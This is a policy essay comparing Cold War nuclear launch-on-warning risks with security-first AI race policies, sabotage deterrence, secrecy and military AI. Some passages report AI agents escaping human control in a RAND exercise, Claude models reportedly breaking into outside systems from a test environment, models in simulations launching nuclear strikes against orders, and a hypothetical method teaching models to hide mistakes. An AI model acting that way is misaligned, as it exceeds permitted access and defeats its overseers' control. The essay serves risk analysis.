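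Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, came closer to measuring the effect of launch on warning itself. He estimated an 18 percent chance that a false alarm or other mishap would have caused a nuclear war during the 44 years of the Cold War if neither side had been under pressure to launch on warning, and a 71 percent chance if both had been under that pressure throughout. That is about 0.5 percent a year without the pressure and 2.8 percent with it.

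Lundgren had to guess many of his inputs. He put the chance of war at 80 percent if officers had not recognised the false warning of November 1979, before a small reduction for alarms that never reach the top of the chain of command. The Petrov incident affects his results more than any other event. He counted it as the only mishap in which a command system mistook a false alarm for an attack, reasoning that Petrov called the alarm false without hard evidence and against procedure. When he left it out, his estimate of the risk from mishaps in the Cold War as it actually happened fell from 35 to 15 percent. If Podvig is right that other officers would have caught the mistake, the incident is weak support for the higher figure. When Lundgren halved or doubled his seven main assumptions together, the combined risk from crises and mishaps ranged from 7 to 91 percent.

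Lundgren also tried to compare the wars that nuclear weapons in general prevented with the risk they created. By his estimate, over 66 years they prevented an average of 1.26 conventional world wars and created a 61 percent chance of a nuclear war. That is about 2.1 world wars prevented for each nuclear war, so the weapons would be worth their risk only if a nuclear war did less than 2.1 times as much damage as a conventional world war. Lundgren thought it could easily do more than five times as much. His method favors the weapons in one respect, because it attributes all of the decline in world wars since 1945 to them.

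Baum and colleagues later identified 14 routes to nuclear war and compiled 60 historical incidents, but they declined to calculate a probability because it would have required "considerable guesswork". That caution seems right for the total probability of nuclear war. But the published numbers show that officials could not safely assume that launch on warning added negligible risk.

### Did the safeguards work, or were people lucky?

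No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war almost zero because leaders know what the weapons would do and take great care to avoid using them. Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, re-examined the reported close calls in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) and argued that none since the Second World War had come close to nuclear war. The American false warnings of 1979 and 1980 fit this view, since officers recognised each one as false.

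Weiner (2023) describes this as the belief that deterrence "fails safe", meaning that when something goes wrong, calmer people prevail, the technical safeguards work, and leaders choose not to launch. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who studies nuclear close calls, attributes the outcome to luck instead. Luck here means that the outcome depended on something nobody had arranged, such as who was on duty or what else was happening that day. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort*, which Pelopidas co-wrote, concludes that individuals sometimes "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol.

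Bruce Blair's account of NORAD suggests that a false warning was more dangerous during a crisis. In a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, he explained that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. On a quiet day, the satellites and radars would both have to be wrong to produce that confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to war, so a false report from either might be enough. None of the serious American computer failures happened during such a crisis, but no safeguard ensured this.

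People can also disagree about a case even when they agree on most of the facts. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. In others, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky down, but the submarine was never close to firing. Even if the first version is true, an optimist can say that involving more than one officer worked as a safeguard, while a pessimist can ask whether someone else in Arkhipov's place would have refused.

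The optimists have the stronger argument about safety outside a crisis, but the Cold War never fully tested the safeguards in a severe crisis with missiles ready to launch on warning. Sagan, quoted by Borrie, was therefore right to call the idea that deterrence works in all circumstances "a belief, not a fact".

### What survivors can learn

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, which rules out a very high risk of one but is consistent with a wide range of lower risks. If the yearly risk was a constant *p*, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 44 years was (1 − *p*)^44.

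| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 44 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 2% | 41% |
| 5% | 10% |

After 44 peaceful years, someone who initially thought yearly risks of 0.1 percent and 1 percent were equally likely should favour the lower figure by only about three to two. In a similar check, Barrett and colleagues found that 37 years without an inadvertent war gave statistical grounds for rejecting only yearly risks above about 8 percent.

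The lack of a nuclear war is also weaker evidence of low risk if a war would have killed the people who keep the records. Imagine 1,000 versions of the Cold War, each with a 2 percent risk of nuclear war per year. About 410 of them would avoid one. If a nuclear war always killed everyone, historians would be alive only in those 410, and all of them would find a record with no nuclear war. Surviving historians would find the same record if the yearly risk had been 0.1 percent, so they could learn very little from it about which risk they had faced. A real nuclear war would probably have left some survivors, so the record is still some evidence.

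Borrie borrows an example from the writer Nassim Taleb about a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. Each meal makes the turkey more confident that people mean it well, until the farmer kills it shortly before Thanksgiving. Borrie compares this to the First World War, which came after a century without a European war as destructive as the Napoleonic wars. The turkey's mistake is to count meals without asking why the farmer is feeding it. Similarly, we learn much less from counting peaceful years than from explaining why a particular alarm did not lead to a launch.

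### What near misses add

Near misses help because researchers can divide the path to war into steps and study the steps that have happened. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, explains that engineers in fields such as nuclear power and spaceflight use this method to estimate the risk of catastrophes that have not yet occurred. He used a simple version to estimate that deterrence would fail about once a century, but warned that the method is difficult to transfer from engineering to deterrence.

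The American data give a fairly good idea of how often warning systems produced false alarms, but almost no evidence of how often a leader would act on one. In the first example, launch on warning left the total risk unchanged if each serious false alarm had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a launch. An analyst who relied only on the record would need about 30,000 such alarms without a launch to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance was lower than this, which would take 15,000 years at two alarms a year.

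A near miss is evidence that dangerous events happen and that they can be stopped. Barrett and colleagues found that assuming fewer false alarms lowered their risk estimate less than proportionally. Fewer alarms meant fewer chances for a mistake, but also fewer past cases of officers handling an alarm correctly. How reassuring a near miss should be depends on what prevented disaster. A radar that correctly shows an empty sky will probably do so again, but an officer's hunch is less dependable.

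The list of known cases is also incomplete. Bennett points out that governments still classify much of the evidence, so there were presumably more close calls than the public record shows. A fuller list could help set a lower limit on the risk, but researchers would still have to agree on which incidents were close calls, and Tertrais and Pelopidas disagree about this.

Near misses can also reduce later risk. Kalanyos's *What Luck Has to Do With It* studied the 1983 war scare, including the Petrov incident and NATO's Able Archer exercise, and found that experiences of nuclear luck can make leaders more careful. If so, estimates based on old incidents may overstate the danger that followed. But leaders can learn only from events they hear about, and Sagan's *Limits of safety* notes that people in the organisations that manage the weapons have interests of their own that hinder learning.

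Because there is so little evidence about the most important step, much depends on who has to prove their case. Sagan wanted the burden to fall on people who predict that nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever, instead of letting them cite what he called "a perfect safety record that never really existed". People who claim that a security measure has benefits should bear the same burden. Nobody can count the attacks that launch on warning prevented or the mistaken wars it nearly caused.

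### Comparing the measures

Even without reliable probabilities, officials can ask how a measure would make accidents more likely and whether anyone could correct a mistake in time. The table compares the main Cold War measures on these two questions.

| Measure | Time pressure | Reversibility | Exposure to accident | Effect on safety information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Extreme, with minutes for a president to decide | None once missiles have left | A false warning can cause a war | Leaves little time to check data or voice doubts |
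| Airborne alert | Low for leaders, since the bombers are already safe from attack on the ground | Commanders can recall bombers but cannot undo a crash | High, and grows with each hour of flight | Crashes abroad exposed the danger to outsiders |
| Loaded bombers on ground alert | High for crews, who must take off within minutes | High, since crews can stop their engines | Moderate, from fires and crashes near the weapons | Few outsiders knew about unsafe warheads until 1990 |
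| Secrecy about weapons | None | Officials can release a secret later but cannot take it back | Indirect, because known flaws may go unrepaired | Keeps warnings from people who could act on them |
| Deploying weapons before their controls are ready | High for engineers with fixed delivery dates | Possible, but refitting is slow and expensive | Highest until the controls catch up | Some faults appear only once the system is in use |
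| Authority for commanders to fire if the president is dead | Lower for the president, high for commanders | Presidents can withdraw the authority but not a launched missile | More people can start a war by mistake | Commanders may be cut off from news that would correct them |
| Missile submarines at sea | Low, since they can retaliate much later | High, since leaders can wait | Little from false warnings, though accidents aboard remain possible | Little direct effect, though their positions must stay secret |

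Launch on warning stands out because it leaves very little time to find a mistake and no way to undo one. The bomber crews of June 1980 could turn their engines off when the alarms proved false, but missiles launched in response to the same alarms could not have been recalled once the faulty chip was discovered.

Submarines were a better choice than most of the other measures because they probably reduced both the risk of deliberate attack and the risk of a war started by mistake. Officials could see this without precise numbers.

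Secrecy raises the total risk mainly by keeping information from the people who assess it. An official who has not heard that a warhead is unsafe in a fire will underestimate the danger of keeping it on a bomber, and may approve an alert that a better-informed official would have cancelled. This effect is easy to overlook because secrecy seldom causes an accident directly.

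## Which AI policies put security first, and what is the case for them?

Governments must likewise compare the danger that a hostile state gains a decisive lead in AI with the danger of an *AI accident*, which is serious harm from an AI system that behaves as nobody in charge of it intended. *Misalignment*, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, could cause such an accident. A *security-first AI policy* puts a lead over rivals, or protection from them, before checks on whether AI systems are safe.

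A policy puts security first if it gives up safety when the two conflict. For example, a company puts security first if it releases a model that failed a safety test because a rival is about to catch up. A company that would hold back that model is not putting security first, even if it guards its models against thieves.

### Speed, secrecy, state projects and military use

Security-first policies take four main forms.

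| Policy | What a government does | What it hopes to prevent | Nearest nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Helps its developers stay ahead and removes obstacles | A rival builds the most powerful AI first | Expanding the missile force to close the "missile gap" |
| Secrecy | Hides research and what the best models can do | A rival copies or steals them | Classified weapon designs |
| A closed state project | Moves the most advanced work into a guarded, state-backed programme | Theft, and private control of a decisive technology | The Manhattan Project |
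| Fast military use | Puts AI into its armed forces before its rivals do | Defeat by better-equipped forces | Putting weapons on alert before their controls were ready |

Governments can combine speed, secrecy and state control, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project, its programme to build the first atomic bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, notes that some people want a government-led AI effort on the same model.

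### Why a lead might matter

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024), made the best-known early case for these policies. He expected companies to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person, and wrote in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that "the United States must win".

His military argument begins with automated research, which might fit a century of military progress into less than ten years if AI systems could do the work of a billion scientists. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a hostile government with that lead could impose its will on other countries.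 It might even be able to disarm a nuclear power by using better sensors to find submarines and tiny drones to sabotage missiles.

If he is right about submarines, superintelligence would undo the safest arrangement of the Cold War and again give countries a reason to fire early.

The argument depends on several untested steps. Research would have to speed up enormously, factories would have to turn the inventions into weapons, and the rival would have to let this happen rather than, say, sabotage the leader's data centres. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, notes that researchers have given comparatively little rigorous attention to how *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would affect competition between the United States and China. AGI usually means AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence.

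The strongest part of the case is that a lead over rivals gives a country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may need to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps by six months, to make sure they can control what they are building. A country with a two-year lead could take those six months and still be 18 months ahead. A country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind a rival that did not pause, so it would probably not pause either. Even a person who fears only accidents therefore has a reason to want a lead.

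But a country with time to spare may not use it for safety. The United States kept adding Minuteman missiles long after it learned that the missile gap was a myth. It had military reasons, and a government with a large lead in AI would probably find reasons of its own. The argument would be much stronger if a government committed in advance to slowing down at a stated point.

Aschenbrenner also considered a safety treaty with China "fanciful", because either side could gain too much by breaking it. He wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else, and he thought this had worked with nuclear weapons. The history is less encouraging. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan. Hatz cites a study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like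 an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their view, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If so, the agreement came after the United States had lost its decisive lead.

Sarah Kreps's "Racing Toward Clarity" makes another argument for speed, that developing AGI faster could make relations between rival powers more stable. The paper is in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania and RAND. The collection's contributors disagree about whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself is more dangerous. The missile gap supports part of each view. Uncertainty about Soviet missiles fed the American build-up, but satellite photographs and a spy, rather than faster building, ended that uncertainty.

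### Guarding the lead

A lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. A trained AI model consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American AI companies were handing their key secrets to China "on a silver platter". A rival that stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could use them to build better AI, and if it was less cautious than the original developer, it could overtake them. North Korea or a terrorist group might also steal a model and use it to design biological weapons.

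Secrecy therefore supports the safety argument as well as the military one, because theft shortens the leader's lead and leaves less time for safety checks. But security can't prevent every leak. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, and Hatz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the case, expects ideas about AI to leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory as closely guarded as Los Alamos. Rivals would then stay close behind, and a team that left its safety work until the last moment would have hardly any time for it. This is a good reason not to count on a long lead, but a weaker argument against guarding a model's weights, because a very large file is harder to steal than ideas that scientists carry in their heads.

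A closed government project would take secrecy further. Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence. A single project could have better security than several companies, and it would end the race between US companies, though not the race with China.

Such a project would not have to put security first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the project's board set firm limits on how much authority AI systems may have, and that oversight become stricter as AI speeds up the research. It also recommends using automated researchers to improve safety as well as capabilities, and working with other countries on ways to verify what each is doing. These rules might not hold if China seemed about to catch up, since the government enforcing them would also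 be competing with China.

### One measure, two futures

AI companies and governments have no past AGI crises to learn from, so researchers have asked experienced people to act out hypothetical ones. Each of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises brings together 10 to 16 participants for two hours. In most exercises, they play senior members of the National Security Council, hear about a crisis in two stages, and recommend what the president should do.

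*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has crossed what it considers the AGI threshold and asks for government support. The players all received the same briefing but differed in how they wanted to respond. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Players who emphasised safety risks considered giving up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

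The players did not assign probabilities, but invented figures can show why they disagreed. Suppose that speeding up halves the risk that the rival gains a decisive lead but raises the risk of a catastrophic AI accident by 50%. For simplicity, suppose also that the two cannot both happen.

| Main danger | Risk of rival's lead, before and after | Risk of AI accident, before and after | Total, before and after |
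|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | 20%, then 10% | 4%, then 6% | 24%, then 16% |
| Misalignment | 4%, then 2% | 20%, then 30% | 24%, then 32% |

The same measure removes a third of the total risk in one future and adds a third in the other. The result also depends on how much speed affects accidents. If speeding up raised the accident risk by only a tenth, the total in the second future would stay at 24 percent, so the measure would do no net harm even where misalignment was the main danger. The players who wanted to speed up might therefore have believed that misalignment was unlikely, or that haste would not make it much worse, and different evidence would settle each belief.

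Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Launch on warning put similar pressure on a president, although the players had months to act instead of minutes.

Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a scenario that RAND ran four times. A huge cyberattack hits the United States, and nobody can tell who is behind it. About a week later in the game, investigators trace it to AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading through computer networks around the world. The players favoured "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. For example, retaliating against China might deter another Chinese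 attack, but it would not stop rogue agents, and it would antagonise a government whose help the United States would need to remove them from Chinese networks.

Some preparations made sense whoever was responsible. The players wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications, experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. Like missile submarines, these would reduce more than one danger. In a RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) similarly treats resilience and risk management as core parts of competing with other countries, not as things that slow it down.

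Military use raises the same difficulty as speed. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a Canadian workshop, warns that countries could decline economically and militarily if they adopt AI too slowly. It also warns that people could gradually lose their place in decisions if their governments adopt too much of it. A general who fears a better-equipped enemy would want AI in the command system soon, while one who fears misalignment would want to wait until somebody had shown it was reliable.

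These exercises are evidence about how people reason, not about what AI will do. The designers chose the crises, and there were few runs. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, used game theory and reached a compatible result, finding that shared risks such as misalignment could give rivals a reason to cooperate.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

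At the start of 2026, American AI policy favored speed almost exclusively. At a summit in India in February, the US delegation promoted American AI leadership and rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

New models that were extremely good at finding security flaws in software then changed the administration's approach. In April Anthropic announced one of them, Mythos, and withheld it from the public because of safety concerns. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May the White House, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to become a "gatekeeper". On 2 June President Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework to evaluate the most advanced models. The same month, his administration applied export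 controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing them out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

Those controls had mixed aims, because keeping a powerful hacking tool from foreign rivals is a security measure that also leaves fewer people able to do harm with it, by mistake or on purpose. The evaluation framework was also mixed, because it was a safety check that the government kept secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials finished it by their August deadline but would not reveal its contents. Only selected companies would know the details, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

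On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and in use
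- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The controls are supposed to cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, where the main worry is people misusing a model. They should also keep models from breaking into computer systems in ways nobody intended, where the worry is the behaviour of the models themselves. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

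The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to some with a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will check them. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

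The auditors resemble the red teams that the Drell panel wanted for nuclear weapons, but those teams could have appealed to cabinet secretaries. An AI company's auditor reports to a committee of that company's board, and the commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord's text leaves room for later laws, but Mascellino reports that Trump has pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules.

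American policy therefore contains real safety checks, but the companies decide what to do when a check would slow them down. Since they are racing one another as well as China, they may often choose speed. Some opponents of new rules care mainly about innovation and economic growth, so not every objection to regulation is a security-first argument.

China has said it intends to improve its AI laws and standards. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the standards could address misaligned models, foreign threats or politically unwelcome output.

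The US and Chinese governments have moved apart on who should make the rules, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) indicates. But China joined the other G20 members in endorsing US-backed principles that favour light regulation and advise against creating new regulators. The principles are not binding, so China can still pass new AI laws.

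## How could security-first AI policies make an AI accident more likely?

A government racing for a lead in AI may accept a higher risk of an AI accident without knowing how much higher. During the Cold War, security measures left leaders too little time to decide, hid flaws from people who might have demanded repairs, and put weapons into service before their controls were ready. Each of these dangers could recur with AI, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

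| Cold War danger | Possible AI counterpart | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to decide on a launch | Governments must decide quickly whether to sabotage a rival's AI project | Arguments and mathematical models |
| Minutes to decide on a launch | Military software acts faster than people can check it | Fast targeting observed in war, escalation only simulated |
| Unsafe weapons that few people knew about | Developers or governments hide failed tests and incidents | Some secrecy observed, its effect on accidents only argued |
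| Weapons deployed before their controls were ready | Developers release AI that they cannot reliably oversee | Gaps in oversight observed, the link to racing modelled and tested in a game |

### Sabotaging a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that no great power would wait while a rival built superintelligence. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other governments would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the fear of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

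Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an attacker would start covertly, for example by disrupting a model's training, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. The main trigger would be an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and build their successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that developers would be especially likely to lose control during a recursion, so deterring one would also help prevent accidents. But MAIM has the same weakness as launch on warning, because a government would have to act on uncertain evidence before it was too late.

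AI research has no clear moment equivalent to a missile launch. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping the development of advanced AI, points out that AI tools speed up researchers gradually. A rival could approach full automation of AI research in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that programs better is usually also better at AI research, whatever its developers intended. Developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and foreign spies would know even less.

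Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. The comparison with cyberattacks is weak, though. Everyone would notice if the power grid went down, so the only doubt is how the United States would respond. With AI, a government might not know whether its rival had crossed the line.

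Judging a rival's AI progress by counting its chips could lead to false alarms. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Analysts could also miss a real advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that required much less money and hardware than its American competitors. Counting chips would not have revealed the improved methods behind it.

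Watching more indicators would prevent fewer false alarms than one might expect. Satellites and radars could check each other because they detected missiles in different ways. But chip purchases, new data centres and rising electricity use are all signs of one large computing project, which may be harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that each sign appears in 1 in 10 harmless projects. If the signs were independent, all three would appear together in 1 in 1,000. But if 1 in 20 harmless projects is a huge cloud service that produces all three, false alarms with all three signs would be at least 50 times as common.

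Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are problems with any race to superintelligence. They think that without cooperation, poor information would drive governments to attack early or by mistake even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government might sabotage its rival without a declared policy of doing so. But such a policy requires spies, cyberweapons and attack plans that are always ready, so they would be ready during a false alarm too.

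The milder kinds of sabotage are much less dangerous than a missile launch. If an attacker corrupts a training run, the developers can usually go back to an earlier copy of the model. MIRI sees this as a weakness of mild sabotage. Even Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises that MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed them down. A government can use mild sabotage by mistake without causing a catastrophe, but mild sabotage probably won't stop a determined rival, and the attacks that might are acts of war.

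The threat of sabotage could also cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, warned with two colleagues of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He later argued, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that a country could escape the threat by building superintelligence first, because the system could then block an attack. A team that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to hurry through its final tests, just when its system is most powerful.

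*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to reach a related result. If rivals can verify each other's progress, they behave more cautiously early in the race, but near the end, a country that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system first. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the benefits, so that countries would have less to lose if a rival won.

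MAIM also conflicts with the usual security-first advice to guard AI projects as closely as possible. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want countries to avoid security measures that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

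Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and protect their facilities so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. This approach applies Wohlstetter and Hoffman's argument for concrete shelters to data centres. It would work best if superintelligence arrived gradually, as Mazarr expects. If recursive self-improvement suddenly put one country far ahead, the other would gain little from having data centres that could survive an attack.

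Nobody has tested any of this. In April 2025 MIRI asked why governments were not yet threatening or sabotaging AI projects, apart from restricting exports. Such sabotage is plausible because states have sabotaged nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea, but China could retaliate much more heavily than any of those countries. Using a simple game-theory model, Root found that the United States and China would sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Mutual sabotage can therefore follow from reasonable choices, but the model doesn't estimate how likely it is.

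### Software without a human pause

Officers could dismiss the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 because they had a few minutes to compare the displays with the sensors. Automated weapons could take away even that time. If each side's software responded to the other's moves within two seconds, the two systems could make ten escalatory moves between them in 20 seconds. An officer who needed three minutes to check the data would still be checking the first alert. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) mentions the fear of such a "flash war", named after the flash crashes that automated trading has caused in stock markets.

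AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders will not let software launch nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have that authority, and American defence legislation calls for keeping a human in the loop. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Political leaders are also unlikely to willingly give up so much power.

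This argument is persuasive about the launch order itself, but less persuasive about the events that lead to it. The same article reports that hypersonic weapons, which use AI to steer around defences, could cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than 10. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American drones hunted hidden missiles and drones in a cycle so fast that a military analysis called it a "90-second war". If software picked the wrong target in a similar conflict between nuclear powers, the other side might respond before anyone recognised the mistake.

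A president could also keep formal control but depend on software for information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme that uses AI to organise and analyse battlefield data. One of its goals is to include nuclear command and communications. In June 1980 even random numbers on a screen kept officers on alert, and a false report of an attack might be harder to doubt if an AI system gave it in clear, confident language.

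Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises. In one set of experiments that Fujimoto and Benz describe, five models played national leaders, and all five escalated, though they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones and rarely launched nuclear attacks. In a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. A 2026 study from King's College London found that models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises.

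The large difference between rare nuclear attacks and 95 percent suggests that the results depend heavily on the scenario and the models. The results are a good reason not to put a language model in charge of a crisis, but no government is known to have put one in charge. The experiments provide little evidence of how often a human leader would follow a model's bad advice.

### When a flaw is a secret

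Secrecy could hide an AI project's flaws from outsiders who would demand a repair, as happened with the W69 warhead. It could also keep rival laboratories from learning that their own systems have the same dangerous flaw.

Suppose five companies use a training method that sometimes teaches models to hide their mistakes, and each company has, say, a 30 percent chance of discovering the problem within a year. If the companies share their findings, there is an 83 percent chance that all five will know about the problem by the end of the year. If they keep their findings secret, that chance is about 1 in 400. This assumes that the companies search independently, and sharing would help less if they all relied on the same inadequate tests.

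Regulators would have similar trouble. One strange failure might look like a minor bug, but the same failure at four companies would suggest a deeper problem. Regulators can notice the pattern only if someone collects the reports and the companies agree on what counts as an incident. Some warning signs never appear in a developer's own records. For example, intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors discovered a Russian-linked propaganda campaign that no AI developer's systems picked up.

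*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race is likely to encourage secrecy, which would hinder public debate, and that it would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. MAIM could add to the secrecy. Arnold thinks a country that feared sabotage would hide its progress and might spread false information about it. Its rival would then have worse information for telling a real threat from a false alarm.

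Some AI safety information is already secret, such as the US government's unpublished evaluation framework. In contrast, Anthropic published its reports of models breaking into other organisations' systems, so other developers could check their own test environments for the same weakness. A closed government project might have classified them. Neither example shows that secrecy has left a dangerous AI flaw unrepaired, so this part of the argument still depends mainly on cases such as the W69.

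Secrecy can also prevent accidents, so whether it helps depends on what is kept secret. Keeping a model's weights secret helps because someone who stole them could run the model without the developer's monitoring, remove its safeguards and train it further.

| Information | Risk of publishing it | Risk of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | Anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards | Outside researchers can study it only if the developer gives them access |
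| Methods that make models more capable | Rivals catch up, leaving less time for safety | Outsiders may not see a dangerous advance coming |
| How to exploit an unrepaired flaw | Attackers can use it | Other developers may not realise they have the same flaw |
| The fact that a model failed a safety test | Embarrassment, and perhaps a hint to attackers | Nobody outside can object to its release |
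| A method for making models safer | It may reveal how a model works or make a rival confident enough to go faster | Rivals keep using less safe systems |

A government could guard model weights closely while requiring companies to report failed tests. If the details were too dangerous to publish, independent experts with security clearances could examine them, much like the red teams that the Drell panel proposed. Ding's study of nuclear locks suggests first sharing safety methods that are simple enough to explain without revealing much about the system.

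Classifying everything would be easier to enforce, but rivals might still get the information. If ideas leak anyway, as Ord expects, foreign spies may learn about a dangerous method before domestic safety researchers do.

### How a race erodes precautions

Fear of losing the race is the main reason to hurry. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumptions behind this fear also imply that hurrying is more dangerous. Superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when developers would be least able to control it. The connection has exceptions, since a slower system might still give a country a large economic or military advantage. But people who expect a sudden, decisive lead should not also assume plenty of time for safety checks.

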